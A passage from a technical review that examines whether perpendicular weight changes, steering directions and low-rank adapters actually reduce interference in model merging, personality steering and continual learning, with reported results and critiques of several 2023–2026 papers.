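These gains are large. *Model Merging* (2026) also reports that, in a smaller CLIP model, lower measured interference came with higher accuracy for all three task counts. So overlap that doesn't show up in the overall cosine seems to reduce accuracy.

The results for language models are less consistent. In *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialised versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one each for mathematics, code and three kinds of question answering. When the specialists were trained with LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a low-rank matrix, the Task Singular Vectors method averaged 56.5 percent, slightly below the 57.3 percent from simply adding the task vectors. It improved all three question-answering scores but reduced mathematics from 26.6 to 19.4 percent and code from 38.5 to 33.6 percent. With specialists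 trained with OFT, which fine-tunes by rotating the weights, the method averaged 56.2 percent, compared with 54.0 percent for simple addition.

Wang and colleagues also show that the merging procedure itself can make perpendicular changes interfere. They split each task vector into two perpendicular components, one that rotates the original weight structure and one that alters it in other ways. TIES, a common merging method, adds up the specialists' changes to each weight and keeps only those with the same sign as the sum. Suppose one specialist's components for one weight are +1 and −4, and another's are +2 and 0. The total changes are −3 and +2, which sum to −1, so TIES keeps only the −3. It discards the second specialist's change because of the first specialist's −4, even though both first components are positive. In tests on mathematics and code, applying TIES to the two components separately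 gave a higher average score at every nonzero strength of the second component that they tried.

### Scrambling the other tasks

In *Interfering with Interference*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues reduce the cosines between task vectors by randomly scrambling each vector before adding them together. They shuffle its layers among layers of the same type and size, flip the signs of randomly chosen columns, or do both. To use the model for one task, they undo that task's scrambling, which restores its vector exactly and leaves the others scrambled. This requires knowing in advance which task the input belongs to. The method therefore stores several models in less space, but it doesn't produce one model with all the skills at once.

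In CLIP, shuffling alone reduced the cosines between three of the eight tasks from 0.018–0.029 to 0.003–0.004, and sign flips reduced them almost to zero. Average accuracy was 69.8 percent for plain addition, 81.3 percent with shuffling, and 89.9 percent with shuffling and sign flips, compared with 90.3 percent for separate models. On eight language tasks with Flan-T5, the full method raised the average from 79.6 to 86.4 percent, the same as separate models.

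Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to greater orthogonality, but this shortens the sum of the interfering vectors only slightly. If all eight vectors have the same length and pairwise cosines of 0.025, the sum of the seven interfering vectors is 2.84 times as long as one vector. Making them exactly perpendicular reduces this to √7, or 2.65, a drop of 7 percent. Even starting from an average cosine of 0.05, the drop would be only 12 percent.

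The loss expansion suggests a better explanation. Scrambling turns the other tasks' vectors into something close to random changes, and the random vector in Ilharco and colleagues' control experiment did little damage. The curvature term can fall sharply even if the interfering vectors stay about the same length, because they no longer point in directions to which the loss is sensitive.

### Perpendicular parts that do very little

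Liu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *GLOBA*, split the weight changes of Llama 2 models into parts by how they overlap with another model's changes. They prove that if two changes to a layer have perpendicular u vectors and perpendicular v vectors, neither can cancel the other's output, and they conclude that such parts do not conflict.

The proof covers a single linear layer, and it doesn't show that task B leaves task A's outputs unchanged. If A's inputs contain some of the directions that B's change responds to, B's change still adds a vector to the output, perpendicular to A's contribution. The next layer may then apply a nonlinear function to a mixture of the two.

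In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding only the fully perpendicular parts of a second model changed benchmark scores by at most 2.2 percent. However, these parts may be harmless because they do almost nothing. When they added the perpendicular parts of an instruction-following model to a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, its score for following instructions rose only from 13.0 to 13.4. Adding all the parts raised it to 38.6, so nearly all of the useful skill was in the parts that overlap, but the mathematics score fell from 49.2 to 45.6 percent.

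When the second model was a code model, adding only its changes to entries that both models had changed in the same direction cut the mathematics score from 51.6 to 5.4 percent. Adding only its changes to entries that the two models had changed in opposite directions cut the score to zero. But adding all of the code model's changes left it at 43.1 percent, so some of the damage must come from adding part of a weight change without the rest, and not from overlap alone.

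### Steering one personality trait moves the others

The same question arises for directions in the hidden state. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Mistral-8B towards or away from the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They derived a direction for each trait from texts labelled high or low on it, then added that direction to the hidden state while the model answered a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait.

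The original directions overlapped, with a cosine above 0.5 between at least one pair. Bhandari and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the overlap, including a symmetric method that adjusts all five directions together until every pairwise cosine is below 10⁻⁸. The table gives the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down in Llama 3 8B.

| Steered trait | Effect on it, original directions | Largest effect on another trait | Effect on it, perpendicular directions | Largest effect on another trait |
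|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | agreeableness, −3.1 |

Making the directions perpendicular reduced the largest side effect only from an average of 3.1 points to 2.9. In Mistral-8B, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Fluency also got worse. For openness in Llama, fluency scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down.

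The steering was very strong, which could hide part of the benefit. The ratings run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference is 4 points, and many of the effects are around 3. If the ratings are already near the ends of the scale, a moderate reduction in the underlying side effect may barely change them.

### Why perpendicular steering directions still interfere

One explanation is that the model doesn't read a trait along the direction used to steer it. Adding a small multiple of the direction f₁ changes trait 2 in proportion to r₂ · f₁, where r₂ is the readout vector for trait 2. Making f₁ perpendicular to f₂ therefore removes the side effect only if r₂ and f₂ point the same way, and the "cat" and "happy" example showed that they don't have to.

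The symmetric method can leave a side effect even though it makes the directions perpendicular. Suppose the directions for two traits are 60 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.5. The method turns each one outwards by 15 degrees. The new direction for trait 1 is then perpendicular to the new direction for trait 2, but only 75 degrees from trait 2's original direction, an overlap of 0.26. If the model still reads trait 2 along its original direction, about half of the side effect remains.

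Bhandari and colleagues also used a stricter test, a greedy method that handles the traits one at a time and removes from each direction any overlap with the earlier ones. The last direction is therefore perpendicular to the original directions of all four other traits. In Llama, the average side effect across all pairs of traits was 1.6 points with this method and 2.2 with the symmetric one. The average effect on the steered trait was about 3 points in size with both, although the greedy method reversed the effect for two traits. Removing overlap with the original directions may therefore help somewhat. But steering any trait, including whichever came last, still moved at least one other trait by 1.9 points or more, so the original directions can't be the only ones that matter.

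In Mistral-8B, steering along the perpendicular neuroticism direction changed neuroticism by only 0.1 points but extraversion by 1.1, which is further evidence that steering and readout directions differ.

Later layers may also create overlap that wasn't there when the steering vector was added. Even a linear layer can do this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so two perpendicular directions come out with a cosine of 0.71. Nonlinear layers add a curvature term like the one for weights, which grows with the square of the steering strength. Weaker steering should then reduce the side effects faster than the main effect. Bhandari and colleagues report results at one strength, so they can't separate the two. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), trait scores often changed almost linearly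 with steering strength while other traits moved as well, which suggests that side effects don't depend on strong nonlinearity.

If later layers mix the traits, fixed perpendicular directions can't prevent interference. To combine traits, *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* instead retrains the probe for each new trait on hidden states that the earlier traits have already changed.

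The traits may also be linked in the model's behaviour. A warmer answer could reasonably be rated higher for agreeableness and lower for neuroticism, however the model produced it. Steering Llama towards openness also raised conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowered neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the steering moved the model along a broader social dimension, which resembles the general good–bad feature that may link the scales in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study.

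*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* tested whether side effects follow a pattern that psychologists have proposed for humans, in which conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism form one cluster and extraversion and openness form another. Only 46 percent of cases fitted this pattern, and no model fitted it completely. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adds that the result of steering two traits together depends on whether the model shows them by default or only when steered. Correlations between human traits therefore explain the side effects only partly. Some of the rest could come from how the traits were measured, because a single language model rated all five and may rate friendly answers as calm and conscientious too. Human ratings would help separate this effect from changes in the steered model.

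### When overlap helps

Overlap can also be useful when two tasks need the same skill. Applying the MNIST vector sometimes improves accuracy on SVHN, as Ilharco and colleagues note, since both tasks require reading digits. They also used a shared skill to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled ones:

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp sentiment}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon text}})$$

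The two vectors in brackets come from training on unlabelled reviews, and their difference adapts the Amazon classifier to Yelp's style. For the smallest T5 language model, this raised accuracy from 88.6 to 89.9 percent, about halfway to the 91.1 percent the model reached with labelled Yelp reviews.

Shared directions can also help when merging scales down every task vector. Suppose two task vectors have length 1 and cosine c, the curvature is h in every direction, and α is one half. The merged model then has only half of τ_A, plus half of τ_B, and A's loss is above its minimum by

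$$\frac{h}{4}(1 - c)$$

Perpendicular vectors give a rise of h/4, and opposite vectors give a rise of h/2. Identical vectors give no rise, because each supplies the half that the other is missing.

Marczak and colleagues found this kind of benefit in practice. For each task, they measured how much of its weight change lies in the space spanned by the merged change's strongest u vectors. This share ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and correlated at 0.88 with how much of the specialist's improvement survived merging. The digit tasks and the satellite tasks were closely aligned with each other and kept the most improvement. Tasks such as recognising car models and textures had little in common with the others and did worst. With eight tasks, the correlation is only suggestive, but it conflicts with the idea that the most perpendicular tasks merge best.

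Overlap becomes harmful again when too many tasks share a direction. If eight tasks share a component and α is 0.3, the merged model contains 2.4 times the right amount of it. This could explain why raising the cosines made Xiong and colleagues' merged model collapse. Marczak and colleagues countered such imbalances by giving every direction in the merged change the same strength, which improved the results.

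In a merge of 7-billion-weight instruction and code models, every kind of overlap that Liu, Li and Zhou tested improved code generation. These included changes to the same entries in the same direction and in opposite directions, both of which had ruined mathematical performance when added separately from the same code model. The merged model solved 31.6 percent of the programming problems, compared with 20.8 percent for the code model alone, but its instruction-following score fell from 31.7 to 29.0.

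## Keeping successive tasks perpendicular during training

Merging combines tasks after a model has learned them separately. When a model learns tasks one after another, training can instead keep each new weight change perpendicular to the earlier ones. Most methods that do this use low-rank adapters.

### Low-rank adapters

Take a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all d² entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices:

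$$W' = W + AB$$

A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The rank r is small, often 8. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

When a hidden state h enters the layer, the adapter takes the inner product of h with each of the r rows of B, then uses the results as weights in a sum of the columns of A. It therefore reads h along the rows of B and writes along the columns of A, so its output always lies in the r-dimensional subspace those columns span.

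Two adapters write into perpendicular subspaces when every column of one A is perpendicular to every column of the other:

$$A_1^{\top} A_2 = 0$$

This is stricter than requiring a zero cosine between the two weight changes, because that cosine can be zero even when both changes write along the same direction, as the previous section showed.

### Penalising overlap with earlier adapters

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced O-LoRA. It builds on orthogonal gradient descent, which stores the gradients of earlier tasks and moves the weights only perpendicular to them. A small step in such a direction leaves the old losses unchanged to first order. Storing those gradients is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so O-LoRA instead uses the columns of the A matrices from earlier tasks. This relies on the hypothesis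 that those columns span the gradient directions that matter.

The first task gets an ordinary adapter. For each later task t, O-LoRA freezes all the earlier adapters, adds a new pair A_t and B_t, and minimises

$$L_t + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \|A_i^{\top} A_t\|^2$$

where L_t is the loss on the new task. The penalty adds up the squared inner products between the new columns and all the old ones, and λ, usually 0.5, sets its weight. After training, the products AB can simply join W, so the model doesn't need to know which task an input belongs to.

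The penalty discourages overlap but doesn't prevent it, and it depends on the columns' lengths as well as the angle between them. If the old column is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 0.36. Shrinking the new column to a tenth of its length reduces the penalty to 0.0036 without changing the angle.

The main tests used T5-large, a language model with 770 million weights, and two series of tasks. The shorter series has four text classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and rating Amazon reviews. The longer has fifteen, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy after training on the last task, averaged over all tasks and three task orders.

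| Training method | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single adapter came from giving each task its own adapter. The penalty added another 9.4 points with four tasks and 8.4 with fifteen. The four-task comparison is cleaner because the settings for the fifteen-task runs include a second weight, λ₂, that doesn't appear in the stated objective.

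Other measurements suggest that the penalty reduces interference. In the smaller T5-base, the penalty made the hidden states for old tasks change less. Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and then on the four tasks. Its MMLU score fell from 37.5 to 33.6 percent with O-LoRA and to 28.6 percent with separate adapters but no penalty. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

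Even a penalty of zero would not guarantee that an old task is safe, because the penalty restricts only the directions that adapters write, and the new adapter can still respond to inputs from the old task. The projected fact edits described earlier instead restrict which inputs an edit responds to.

### Room for 512 subspaces

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d/r mutually perpendicular subspaces of dimension r, because each subspace takes up r of the d dimensions. At a width of 4,096 and rank 8, the limit is 512 subspaces. The limit applies to each weight matrix separately, so adding layers doesn't raise it.

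A lower rank leaves room for more perpendicular subspaces. At rank 2, a width of 4,096 has room for 2,048 of them. O-LoRA's average accuracy with T5-base was 73.0 percent at rank 2 and 74.2 percent at rank 16, so a small rank may be enough for simple tasks.

Requiring only a zero cosine between whole weight changes would allow far more of them. Treated as lists of weights, two matrices with one nonzero entry each are perpendicular if those entries are in different positions. Combining eight entries from different rows and columns gives a change of rank 8, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows 4,096²/8, or about 2.1 million, such changes that all have zero cosines with each other, though many of them would write along the same directions.

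The space also restricts new tasks before it is full. If the preferred directions of task t were random, an average of (t − 1)r/d of their squared length would lie in the subspaces of earlier tasks. This share reaches one half at the 257th task. Related tasks would lose more, since their preferred directions are likely to overlap with those already in use.

The number of nearly perpendicular subspaces has no such hard limit. For two random subspaces of rank 8 at this width, the squared overlaps between their directions add up to 1/64 on average, compared with 8 for identical subspaces. As with single directions, adding more subspaces increases the total overlap but not the average overlap between each pair.

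### Avoiding shared weights

Yang, Ning and colleagues (2024) introduce another method, N-LoRA, in *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* They argue that orthogonality is the wrong target because two orthogonal weight changes can still alter the same weights, which they call a collision. They propose that the two changes, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, should never alter the same weight, and state a theorem that this condition implies ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ = 0. Pichat and colleagues mistakenly credit N-LoRA to the O-LoRA paper.

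The theorem is false. A counterexample is

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These matrices have no nonzero entries in the same position, but both write along the first direction, and ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ has a 1 in its upper right corner. The proof multiplies entries from different columns as if they were in the same position. Avoiding collisions guarantees only a zero cosine between the two changes. Conversely, two changes can write into perpendicular subspaces even if their nonzero entries occupy exactly the same positions, so neither condition implies the other.

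In practice, N-LoRA also discourages collisions rather than forbidding them. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of AB, which pushes most of them towards zero. If each of two tasks used a random 10 percent of the entries, only about 1 percent of all entries would be used by both.

With T5-large, N-LoRA reached 78.8 percent on the four tasks and 72.4 percent on the fifteen, compared with 75.8 and 69.6 percent for O-LoRA. N-LoRA also reduced O-LoRA's overlap measure from an average of 26.38 to 6.47 without penalising it directly.

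However, N-LoRA also made the updates much smaller. The average nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, fell from 6.80 to 0.14 on the first task. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the updates use fewer dimensions, but dividing a matrix by 49 would reduce its norm just as much without changing its rank. Smaller updates do less damage at any angle, according to the loss expansion in the previous section.

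The overlap measures also depend on the size of the updates. One of them, based on the product ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂, fell about 400-fold. If both updates shrank 49-fold without changing direction, it would fall about 2,400-fold. The comparison is rough because the norms are for only one task, but the drop is not evidence that the angles changed.

Adding the orthogonality penalty to N-LoRA raised the score on the four tasks by 0.7 points, to 79.5 percent, but lowered the score on the fifteen tasks by 1.0 point, to 71.4 percent. The comparison between N-LoRA and O-LoRA is also confounded by training length. N-LoRA trained for ten passes through the data, while the O-LoRA scores are identical to those in the original paper, which used one pass.

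### Protecting directions the model already uses

O-LoRA protects the directions of earlier adapters but not what the model learned in pre-training. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSFT, which protects directions in the existing weights. Before each task, OSFT uses singular value decomposition to split every weight matrix into parts σuvᵀ. It freezes the parts with the largest σ and trains the others, keeping their u and v vectors perpendicular to the frozen ones. It freezes more of the parts in layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input.

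OSFT tries to avoid directions in which the old loss curves steeply. Calculating that curvature takes too much computation for a large model, so OSFT assumes that the directions with the largest singular values are a good substitute. Nayak and colleagues checked one matrix in Granite 8B with inputs from an earlier task. Without the factor σ, the average responses along the first three directions were 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and they kept declining along the rest. Because the old inputs produced so little response along those remaining directions, changing them should do little harm, at least in this matrix.

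With T5-large, OSFT scored 75.9 percent on the four-task series and 71.3 percent on the fifteen-task series, 0.1 and 1.7 points above O-LoRA. The gain was larger on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes code, mathematics and German text simplification. Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 48.4 percent on TRACE with OSFT and 41.3 percent with O-LoRA.

OSFT's whole advantage over O-LoRA came from learning the new tasks better. It forgot slightly more, with scores on earlier tasks falling by 7.1 points on average, compared with 6.2 for O-LoRA. Adding these losses back gives an average score immediately after learning each task of about 54.6 percent for OSFT and 46.7 percent for O-LoRA. OSFT probably learned better because it trained about 56 percent of the parameters, while O-LoRA trained about 1 percent.

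OSFT protected older abilities unevenly. After training on the TRACE tasks, the model's MMLU score rose from 46.6 to 47.7 percent, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 26.1 to 7.7 percent.

### Random projections and merged adapters

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives tasks nearly perpendicular subspaces without a penalty. Each task has a random matrix A, which stays frozen while training adjusts B. In the paper's notation, the adapter applies A to the input first, so A determines which directions the adapter reads. The subspaces for different tasks are nearly perpendicular because random directions overlap very little in thousands of dimensions.

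They tested this by merging four adapters for Llama 3 8B, trained on language understanding, mathematics, code and refusing harmful requests. The table shows scores before and after adding the adapters together with equal weights. The code score is the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

| Task | LoRA alone | LoRA merged | LoRI alone | LoRI merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 87.1 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
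| Mathematics | 64.4 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| Code | 34.7 | 13.0 | 43.2 | 40.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 91.6 | 84.4 | 92.8 | 86.6 |

Merging lowered ordinary LoRA's score on code by 21.7 points and LoRI's by only 2.7, but LoRI lost more than LoRA on language understanding and mathematics. We would expect a more consistent benefit if nearly perpendicular reading directions generally reduced interference.

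A second version of LoRI trains only 10 percent of the entries in each B, chosen separately for each task, so two tasks share about 1 percent of the entries. It did worse after merging than the dense version on all four tasks. Its mathematics score, for example, fell from 62.7 percent to 45.2 percent. This is evidence that avoiding shared trained entries is not enough to prevent interference, although a dense A spreads each entry's effect over many weights in the product AB.

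Zhang and colleagues also used LoRI to learn tasks in sequence, starting with safety training. The successive tasks share the same A and rely on the sparse choice of entries in B, so the experiment doesn't test perpendicular projections.

### Perpendicular gradients and shared abilities

When a model trains on several tasks at once, each task produces its own gradient. Ortho-LoRA, from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, changes two gradients only if their inner product is negative, which means that a small step for one task would raise the other's loss. It then replaces the gradient g₁ by

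$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), removing g₁'s component along g₂ leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to g₂. Ortho-LoRA does this separately for the A and B matrices. It changes only conflicting gradients, so training on one task can still improve another.

The test used three language tasks and RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights. The average score was 88.4 with ordinary joint training, 89.6 with Ortho-LoRA and 89.9 with a separate adapter for each task. Ortho-LoRA recovered 80 percent of the loss from sharing an adapter, though the paper's abstract gives 95 percent. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 without projection gave 89.2, about two thirds of Ortho-LoRA's gain. Because all the tasks remain available throughout training, the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting.

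*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BADIT, a method based on the idea that different tasks use the same underlying abilities. BADIT therefore keeps the abilities separate and lets the tasks share them. It splits each weight matrix into a frozen remainder and several adapters built from the components with the largest singular values. The adapters start out perpendicular, and each has an adjustable weight. During training, BADIT regroups the components so that gradients are similar within an adapter and close to perpendicular between adapters.

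The experiments used six models with 2 to 9 billion weights and fifteen tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Scores are in ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. When the models learned the tasks in sequence, BADIT scored on average 2.68 points higher than GainLoRA, an earlier method that also uses several adapters. With Qwen3-8B, BADIT scored 50.9, compared with 50.1 without the perpendicular start, 49.7 without regrouping and 48.1 without either.

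Both steps seem to help, but it is less clear that perpendicularity is the reason. The angles between the adapters' gradients stayed near 90 degrees, as intended. But regrouping sorts existing parts by their gradients without immediately changing the model's output, so the wide angles between groups are partly a result of the sorting. The perpendicular start also places the adapters in the model's largest singular directions, which could help for other reasons.

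### Penalising only some of the overlap

In *ELLA*, Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to strict orthogonality because it leaves fewer directions for each successive task and prevents the model from reusing what it learned from related tasks. The previous section described cases in which shared directions helped.

Their method adds up all the past weight changes in one matrix, W_past, and penalises a new change ΔW by

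$$\lambda\, \|\Delta W \circ W_{\text{past}}\|^2$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Suppose past tasks changed one weight by 2 and another by 0.1. In the simplified problem that Das Biswas and colleagues solve exactly, with λ = 1, the new task makes 20 percent of the change it would otherwise make to the first weight and 99 percent of the change to the second. ELLA therefore protects the weights that earlier tasks changed most and leaves the rest nearly free.

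This rule is only loosely related to whether overlap is helpful or harmful. Because the penalty squares each product, it discourages changes in the same direction as a past change as much as changes in the opposite direction. If one earlier task raised a weight by 2 and another lowered it by 2, the changes sum to zero and the weight gets no protection. The penalty also compares individual entries, so two changes can write along the same direction without being penalized, like the pair of matrices in the N-LoRA counterexample.

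ELLA's results are nevertheless strong. With T5-large, it reached 79.9 percent on the four-task series, 73.6 on the fifteen-task one and 40.0 on TRACE. Training on all the tasks at once gave 80.0, 76.5 and 41.75. The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a surprise:

| Training method | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks | TRACE, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
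| O-LoRA | 69.5 | 66.8 | 28.5 |
| ELLA | 77.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 |

O-LoRA did worse than a single unprotected adapter on the four tasks and hardly better on the other two series. It did not run out of room, because four adapters of rank 8 occupy only 32 of 4,096 dimensions. A more plausible explanation is that O-LoRA kept new tasks from reusing what earlier tasks had learned. In one order of the fifteen tasks, its forward transfer score with this model was −0.140, meaning it learned new tasks less well than separate training would, while ELLA scored 0.025. Poorly chosen settings for O-LoRA could have the same effect.

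### Does lower overlap explain the gains?

The clearest evidence that the orthogonality penalty helps is O-LoRA's original four-task comparison, in which only the penalty changed and accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Later studies have not consistently found a benefit. In the sequential tests of Wang and colleagues for BADIT, O-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA on four of six models and lost on two. It scored 0.4 points higher on average, but a single model's scores typically varied by 2 or 3 points between runs with different task orders.

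Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, also found no significant difference between the two methods, using an image model and ten groups of image classes. The smallest angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces was about 60 degrees with either method. Steele concludes that orthogonality penalties don't help when tasks are already well separated. But 60 degrees corresponds to an overlap of 0.5, and O-LoRA did not increase the angle, so the experiment didn't test what an increase would do.

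Steele's other results are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. In the fitted formula, forgetting increases as subspaces become more separate, which Steele attributes to differences between the tasks. The correlation was negative for pairs of image tasks (−0.51) but positive in an analysis by layer (0.53).

Training conditions can matter more than any of the penalties. In the tests by Das Biswas and colleagues, a single unprotected adapter scored 39.3 percent on the four tasks with T5-large and 74.9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model is ten times as large, has a different architecture, and was trained at a tenth of the learning rate. Scores for the same method and model also vary between papers. O-LoRA scored 75.8 percent with T5-large in its original paper and 71.6 percent in the ELLA paper, and this 4.2-point difference is larger than N-LoRA's lead of 3.0 points.

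Keeping tasks in separate adapters clearly reduces forgetting, and O-LoRA's penalty helped in at least one fairly clean test. The later methods' gains have other likely causes, such as smaller updates in N-LoRA and more trainable weights in OSFT. ELLA also selectively shrinks updates. As with fact editing, a clean test would vary the overlap while keeping the size of the updates, the number of trainable weights and the amount of training fixed.

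### From fifteen tasks to hundreds

None of these tests comes close to filling the available space. T5-large has a width of 1,024, enough for 128 perpendicular subspaces of rank 8, so fifteen tasks use 12 percent of the dimensions. At a width of 4,096, they use 3 percent. The results therefore can't show how O-LoRA behaves when little space remains, or confirm ELLA's warning about that case.

Many of the fifteen tasks are also similar to one another. Four classify the sentiment of reviews, three sort texts by topic and three judge whether one text follows from another. Methods that let related tasks share weights have an advantage on such a series, but they might lose it with hundreds of unrelated tasks.

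The gap between these methods and training on all tasks at once is larger for the longer series. With T5-large, it rises from 4.2 to 6.9 points for O-LoRA, from 1.2 to 4.1 for N-LoRA, from 4.1 to 5.2 for OSFT and from 0.1 to 2.9 for ELLA. Two series with different tasks are not enough to extrapolate a trend, but they give no reason to assume the losses level off.

The alternatives to strict orthogonality also have limits. If each task used a random 10 percent of the weights, as in the earlier example for N-LoRA, 22 tasks would together use about 90 percent of them. ELLA needs the same amount of storage for any number of tasks, but its penalty restricts new updates more as tasks accumulate. If past updates were random and equally large, the typical entry of W_past would grow as the square root of the number of updates, and the penalty would grow in proportion to the number itself. The same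 new change would therefore incur 400 times the penalty after 400 tasks as after one. OSFT divides up the same space again before every task, so it never runs out of space, but an old task that depends on small singular values can lose its protection.

The papers on O-LoRA and ELLA both list scaling to hundreds of tasks as an open question, but crowding could be tested with fewer. At rank 64, a width of 1,024 has room for only 16 perpendicular subspaces, so the existing fifteen tasks would nearly fill it. In both papers, the rank comparisons go only up to 16 and use only the four-task series.
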